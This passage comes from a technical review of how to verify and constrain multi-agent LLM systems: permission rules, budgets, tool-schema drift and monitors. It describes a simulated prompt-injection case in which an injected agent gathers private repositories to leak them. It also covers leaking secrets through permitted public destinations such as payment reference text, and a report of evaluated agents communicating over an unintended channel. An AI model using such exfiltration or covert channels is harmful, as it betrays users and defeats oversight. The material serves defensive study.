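Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar rule that forbids any task from combining three things: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. Once an agent has held a permission with one of these properties, the task's record keeps that property even if the agent gives the permission back. Subagents share the record, so starting a new one doesn't clear it. The system refuses any permission that would complete the set, so it is an invariant that the record never contains all three.

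They illustrate this with a simulated attack, using numbers they made up. An agent is summarising public reports of software faults, and one report contains hidden instructions to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92, the agent asks for access to one private repository after another, and gets access to eight. At minute 96 it asks to write to a public repository, and the system refuses. By minute 111 the agent has lost access to all eight. At minute 125 it asks again for write access, and the system still refuses, because the agent may remember what it read.

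The access ran out because this system also has a budget for permissions, which all subagents share. Extra permissions use more of the budget the more powerful they are and the longer the agent holds them. This limits how much private code an injected agent can access, and for how long. It can't limit the harm done, since copying a secret takes only seconds.

The invoice team reads e-mail from strangers, looks up confidential bank details and sends payments, so it breaks the rule of three every time it does its job. Parkinson and colleagues suggest exceptions that the owner approves one by one, and here the human approver could approve them. Their proposal leaves open how to share such a record among agents that belong to different owners.

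### Leaks through a permitted destination

Even a team with exactly the right permissions can misuse them. Tran-Truong and colleagues study monitors that check who acts, for what purpose, with which kind of data, by which operation, towards which destination, and under which chain of grants, but ignore the message's content and length. They prove that if any such monitor allows a destination that outsiders can observe, it can let any secret through to them.

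The proof starts with some harmless message that the monitor allows because it allows the destination. If the text is replaced with a secret and everything else stays the same, the monitor can't distinguish the two messages. It therefore allows the secret too, and the outsider reads it.

The test results match the theorem. In 45 attacks with several rounds of messages, an unprotected agent leaked data 38 times. With DelegateGuard, it leaked data 9 times, always in the one workflow that was meant to post publicly, as a comment on a code review.

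Another monitor in the same tests checked message content and blocked every message that contained the secret. It stopped all the leaks, but it let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish in a set of complete workflows, because some agents are supposed to deliver confidential text to the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control, with content checks only where outsiders can see the destination.

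The invoice system has such a destination. A bank transfer usually carries a short reference text that the recipient can read. If the payment agent writes that text, it can send a supplier any information it has, a few words at a time, even if every payment is properly approved. The company can prevent this by having ordinary code fill in the reference text with the invoice number.

### Whether static checking still applies

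Dantas and colleagues are sceptical about checking such systems in advance, because static methods need a finite workflow and most agents in use write their plans as they go. They also found no system that both gives sound guarantees about whole runs and handles open-ended plans.

This is right about the plan but less convincing about permissions and spending, because the two induction proofs do not depend on the plan. They are finished before the first agent starts, and they cover plans that nobody has thought of. They require control over a few steps, such as starting an agent, passing on a permission or paying for a call.

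VeriGuard, a Google system described in the survey, works partly this way. It writes and verifies a policy before deployment, then uses it to filter the agent's actions. The policy must be finite and fixed in advance, as Dantas and colleagues object, but a finite policy can govern an unlimited number of plans, just as the rule P(b) ⊆ P(a) does.

Requirements about order are harder to verify, because whether approval comes before payment may depend on the plan. One response is to check each plan after the model writes it and before anything runs, as TACIT does for Scala programs. Other tools have the model write code along with conditions that must hold before and after it runs, and use the Dafny verifier to check them. Dantas and colleagues report that one such tool, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs for 86% of a standard set of programs. A system also has to handle the proofs that fail,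 and having the model repeatedly rewrite its plan costs money.

A developer can also verify templates instead of individual plans, much as ZipperGen's proof covers every workflow in its language. In the invoice system, one verified component could accept payment requests from any agent, obtain the approval itself and then pay. "No payment before approval" would then hold for every plan, provided this component is the only route to the bank.

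The last option is to restrict the design, for example by allowing only two levels of agents, three fixed types of helper and no new tools. This makes most of the earlier methods usable again, but it may prevent the model from finding a better way to organise the work. The evidence on how much that matters is mixed. Karten and colleagues report that Prime Agent raised the score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, from 30% to 95.5%. They caution that their comparison with other software relies on published scores and doesn't isolate the cause. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, the choice of software made little difference to the final results. In the Factorio run with 633 subagents, the model never went beyond one level, so a limit on depth wouldn't have affected the run, though a limit on the number of subagents might have.

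## Keeping the running system within what was verified

The 2-dollar limit on a batch of invoices depends on facts that can change after the proof is finished. The provider can raise its prices, the author of a tool can release a new version, and a colleague can give two agents a shared folder. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would no longer describe the system. The company therefore needs to know which facts its proofs rely on, what keeps each one true, and how it would notice if one stopped being true.

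| Assumption | What enforces it | Sign that it has failed | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have only the listed tools | The gateway refuses unlisted or altered tools | A definition differs from the approved copy, or a test call gets a new answer | Permission rules, then the order of events |
| A model call costs at most 4 cents | Limits on prompt and output length | The provider's bill exceeds the company's own record | The cost calculation |
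| Each agent makes at most 10 calls | A saved counter in the coordination code | The provider lists more requests than the counter | The counter's code |
| Only the approver can approve a payment | The component that holds the bank token | A payment has no matching approval | The order of events |
| The language model may pick any available action | Nothing, because the proof allows every choice | Cannot fail | Price per call and measured success rates, after a change of model |
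| Agents communicate only through the modelled channels | A sandbox that blocks other files and connections | One agent's test string appears in another's prompt | The order of events and the information-flow check |

### Tools that change after approval

An MCP server publishes an input schema for each tool, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a change to Desktop Commander, a server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A rule that blocks dangerous commands in one shell may miss them in another.

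Developers usually ask whether an update is backward compatible, but this is the wrong question for permissions. Let S be the set of calls that the old version accepts, and S′ the set that the new version accepts. The update is compatible if S ⊆ S′, because every old call still works. It adds no authority if S′ ⊆ S, because no new call has become possible. A compatibility check therefore approves every update that simply lets the agent do more. (Ameur and colleagues compare only arguments that affect authority, but they count every argument as one of these unless the client has marked it harmless.)

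A study of 604 releases of 39 MCP servers found 580 compatible changes to tools. Of these, 412 let the tool accept something new, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that controls something important, such as where the tool sends data. The 76 were concentrated in a few servers, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP tools in general. The researchers also checked whether eight MCP clients and scanners ask for new approval when a schema widens. They found none that does, though they could not determine this for two.

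The simplest safe policy is to ask for approval again after every change to a tool's definition, which would have required 2,004 new approvals for the tools in this sample. The rule that Ameur and colleagues propose would have required 645, because it doesn't require approval for new descriptions or for changes that only narrow what a tool accepts. A proof under free choice can also ignore descriptions, because a misleading description only affects which of the available calls the model picks.

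A proof in Coq, a proof language similar to Lean, shows that a chain of updates adds no authority if no single update does. But the program that judges each update has no such proof. In a test, an earlier version of that program approved 27 of 330 updates that added authority. Both causes of these errors have since been fixed.

Comparing schemas can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if its schema stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) looks for such changes by repeating identical test calls over several weeks. Seven tools gave different results although the recorded versions of their servers had not changed, and the program's own check refused only three of them. Nobody has established whether the changes were attacks or ordinary updates. Watching a public registry would not have helped, because the one studied in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) doesn't keep versions of tool definitions.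 If a tool can move money, the company should run a fixed copy of the tool's code.

### Calls, approvals and models

When a crash interrupts a model call, the coordinator cannot determine whether the provider will bill for it. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves one call and the most tokens it could use before contacting the provider, then corrects the figure afterwards. If the outcome remains unclear, it charges the maximum. In the invoice team, an interrupted call would count as one of the agent's ten calls and be charged at the full 4 cents, even if it never reached the provider. A crash could therefore end a batch early but couldn't push it over the limit.

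An approval has to match the payment that follows it. In Agenra, a policy language by Shivakumar and colleagues, each approval covers one exact call, and the system uses it up before the tool runs. An agent needs a new approval if it edits the message after it is approved or retries after the tool fails.

Software may also skip an approval that its settings seem to require. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, it created an e-mail draft without asking them, even though they had set the permission to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but the invoice company should check for unapproved payments by comparing the bank's list of payments with the approval records instead of relying on a setting.

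A proof under free choice remains valid when the language model changes. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) likewise proves its monitor sound without assuming anything about the model's behaviour, provided that the monitor intercepts every action and interprets it correctly. Such proofs are useful because companies often buy models as components that change on the vendor's schedule (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

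The exception is a model whose judgement the proof assumes is reliable, such as the model that summarises confidential documents in TACIT. Replacing that model means examining the assumption again. The new model may also divide the same text into more tokens, so the company has to recalculate the 4 cents.

### Channels missing from the design

Agents may also communicate in ways the design leaves out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI communicated through a channel their designers had not intended.

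Agents that are separated in one way can still be connected in another. *Metis* (2026) can give each child agent its own working copy of a code repository, but this does not separate the agents' network access or credentials. Tether, a monitor by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), runs each command in a temporary sandbox first and records the files and network addresses it touches. This can reveal a connection that isn't visible in the command's text, for example when a script opens a shared file.

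### Checking new agents and tools

When an agent a wants to start a child with permissions R and budget β, the coordination code can decide by comparing the request with what a holds. Let P(a) be the permissions of a and m(a) the money it has left. The code admits the child only if

R ⊆ P(a) and β ≤ m(a),

and it subtracts β from m(a) before the child starts. Suppose the coordinator has 1.50 dollars left and requests two readers with 80 cents each. The code admits one reader, which leaves 70 cents, and refuses the other. The comparison and the subtraction have to happen as a single step, for the same reason that a shared budget needs a lock.

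*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes coordination code written in Lean that makes this comparison. They proved that a child's permissions at creation never exceed its parent's. Their budget theorem covers one batch of loans from parents to children, and they say that covering later loans and returned money requires another invariant.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, applies the same two conditions and adds others. A person must sign for every new agent, and the tree of agents can have at most five levels by default. Requests for approval always go to that person, so a parent agent cannot approve its own child's payment.

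The check also needs a rule for blank fields. In Concordat, Sikaroudi does not allow a child to have an unlimited amount of anything that is limited for its parent. *Metis* calculates a child's tools from the parent's tools, two lists of allowed tools and one list of forbidden tools:

child's tools = (parent's tools ∩ profile's list ∩ request's list) \ forbidden tools.

If both lists of allowed tools are missing, the child gets all of its parent's tools except the forbidden ones. This respects attenuation, but a reader agent that the payment agent starts this way could submit payments. A safer default is to give the child only the tools that the request names.

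A newly found tool needs a different comparison, because no agent holds it yet. As with resources acquired outside, the company can list in advance the effects that a task may have, and admit a tool only if the list includes all of its possible effects. If a currency converter runs on someone else's server, the server's owner sees every amount that the agents convert, so the company can admit the converter only if the list allows amounts to leave the company. A tool that can edit the supplier register should fail the comparison, because the proof about payees relies on the register.

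### Which changes need a new proof

An admission check is enough when a change is a step the induction already covers, such as starting a child within its parent's permissions. The proof must be redone if someone changes the check itself or code that the proof describes.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Another reader, funded by the coordinator | Admission check |
| A tool whose effects are all on the agreed list | Admission check |
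| A permission removed or a budget lowered | A check that the system can still pay invoices |
| A higher price per call | New cost calculation |
| A new language model | New price per call and new measurements |
| A wider permission rule | New solver queries, then a new search of the order of events |
| Different code for approvals or retries | New search of the order of events |
| A new shared folder or a new route to the bank | All proofs that involve information flow or payments |

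The first row assumes that the proof about the order of events covers any number of readers. If the coordinator waits for exactly three reports, that assumption is false, and the company has to repeat the search.

Few changes require repeating every check. Dantas and colleagues say that stating properties separately lets a developer recheck one group without the others. A price rise, for instance, can't affect the rule that approval comes before payment, so that rule doesn't need rechecking.

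People forget to repeat checks, so it is better to automate them. In *L3M*, a change that breaks a proved property does not compile. A company whose coordination code is in Python can instead store a fingerprint of everything the proofs used, including the permission rules, tool definitions, code and prices. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the files, and it changes if any of them does. The system can then refuse to start a batch if the current fingerprint differs from the stored one.

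### Who verifies the enforcement code?

These safeguards are also programs and can have faults. None of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed in spring 2026 has verified enforcement code. Eleven define their policies formally to some degree, for example with security labels, typed languages or temporal logic. Two of the 21, f-secure and FORGE, include a formal analysis of the architecture, but their implementations are unverified.

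The sample is small, and Michael and Roesner built it by following citations from well-known papers. They included only systems in which individual users can set permissions, so the result doesn't cover rules a company imposes on everyone. They argue that verifying enforcement code is worth the effort because the code is a small part of an agent system and has to handle actions that nobody anticipated.

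Some later systems have begun to close this gap. Agenra checks calls with a compiled Lean program whose functions have proofs, and *L3M* proves properties of the checks it actually runs. Both still rely on unproved components, such as Agenra's Python code and the Lean compiler. Tether's policy engine is also in Lean, but its guarantee depends on the operating system, the software that traces commands, and the step that interprets what they did.

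### Safe but unable to finish

A monitor can enforce every rule correctly while the company's invoices go unpaid. The "verifier tax" that Dantas and colleagues reported comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. A verifier checked each proposed action against the rules, and the agent could revise rejected actions.

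In the study mentioned earlier, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings under 5% of tasks ended safely and correctly. The study also measured the same models without a verifier.

| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier | Of all tasks, safely | Completed with verifier | Of all tasks, safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
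| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and it rose slightly in three of the four rows when the verifier was added. The table therefore does not show that blocking unsafe actions reduced safe success, although the word "tax" implies that it did. With the added planning and verification steps, the agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

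Many violations involved invented identifiers. In one retail task without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The invoice system has a similar safeguard if it takes every account number from the supplier register.

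The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result, but a payment system should never have such a default. The study is therefore weak evidence about monitors that follow exact rules and always refuse a forbidden action.

Nobody has replicated the figures, but Dantas and colleagues cite two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule. On the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents.

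In simulated missions by Kekatos and colleagues, however, four out of five episodes with a refused action still reached an acceptable outcome. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short Python checks before each tool call can even raise task success, because they stop the agent from making changes that would ruin the rest of the task.

What happens after a refusal probably matters a great deal. *Soteria* (2026) shows the agent a simplified flowchart of the steps that remain, so the agent can choose another one. A developer can also check in advance that a way forward exists. Let "done" mean that an invoice is paid, rejected or handed to a person. The requirement

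AG (refused → EF done)

means that some continuation after every refusal leads to "done". Under free choice, the model might never take it. But if the coordination code hands the invoice to a person once the agent has used its ten calls, the developer can prove the stronger requirement AG (refused → AF done), assuming that every call eventually ends.

This proof doesn't show how many invoices will need to be handled by a person. If an agent normally needs 6 calls for its share of a batch and refusals double that number, it will reach its limit of 10 before it finishes. The company should therefore measure how much work the agents complete with the monitor and the limits switched on.

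### Questions for a system described as "verified"

A reviewer can learn a lot from asking for details:

1. **What is the exact property?** "No payment leaves the account without an approval for that amount" is a property that someone can check, whereas "secure" is not.
2. **Does the proof concern the running code or a description of it?** If it concerns a description, someone should explain how they compared the two.
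3. **Which parts have no proof?** *L3M* sets a good example by listing, for each guarantee, the theorem, what it rests on and what it leaves open.
4. **Which assumptions concern the deployment?** *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states, for instance, that every protected action must pass through the monitor and that the agent can't control the monitor. *Proof of Execution* (2026) includes such assumptions as named terms in its formula for the guarantee, so a reader can see how much depends on them.
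5. **Does the result cover every run?** It may hold only up to a certain number of steps or agents.
6. **Does the check fail when someone breaks the design on purpose?** The developers should be able to show a counterexample for a reader that can pay.
7. **When did the check last run, and what has changed since?** The answer should include tools and prices as well as code.
8. **How much work does the system finish with all its checks active?** The figure should count only tasks completed without a violation.

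The reviewer should also ask whether "verified" means that a language model read the code and reported where it differs from the documentation. This check might find that the documentation gives a limit of 10 calls while the code allows 20, and a developer can then confirm the fault. An empty report proves very little, because the model may have overlooked something and could give a different answer next time. Sistla and colleagues similarly object that a language model reviewing an agent's commands can't provide a formal guarantee, because its answers are probabilistic and prompt injection can influence them. A comment in the code could also mislead a model checking that code.

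A language model that reads the code might notice something a proof can't reveal, such as a shared folder missing from the description. The developer can then add the missing part to the description and run the proof again.
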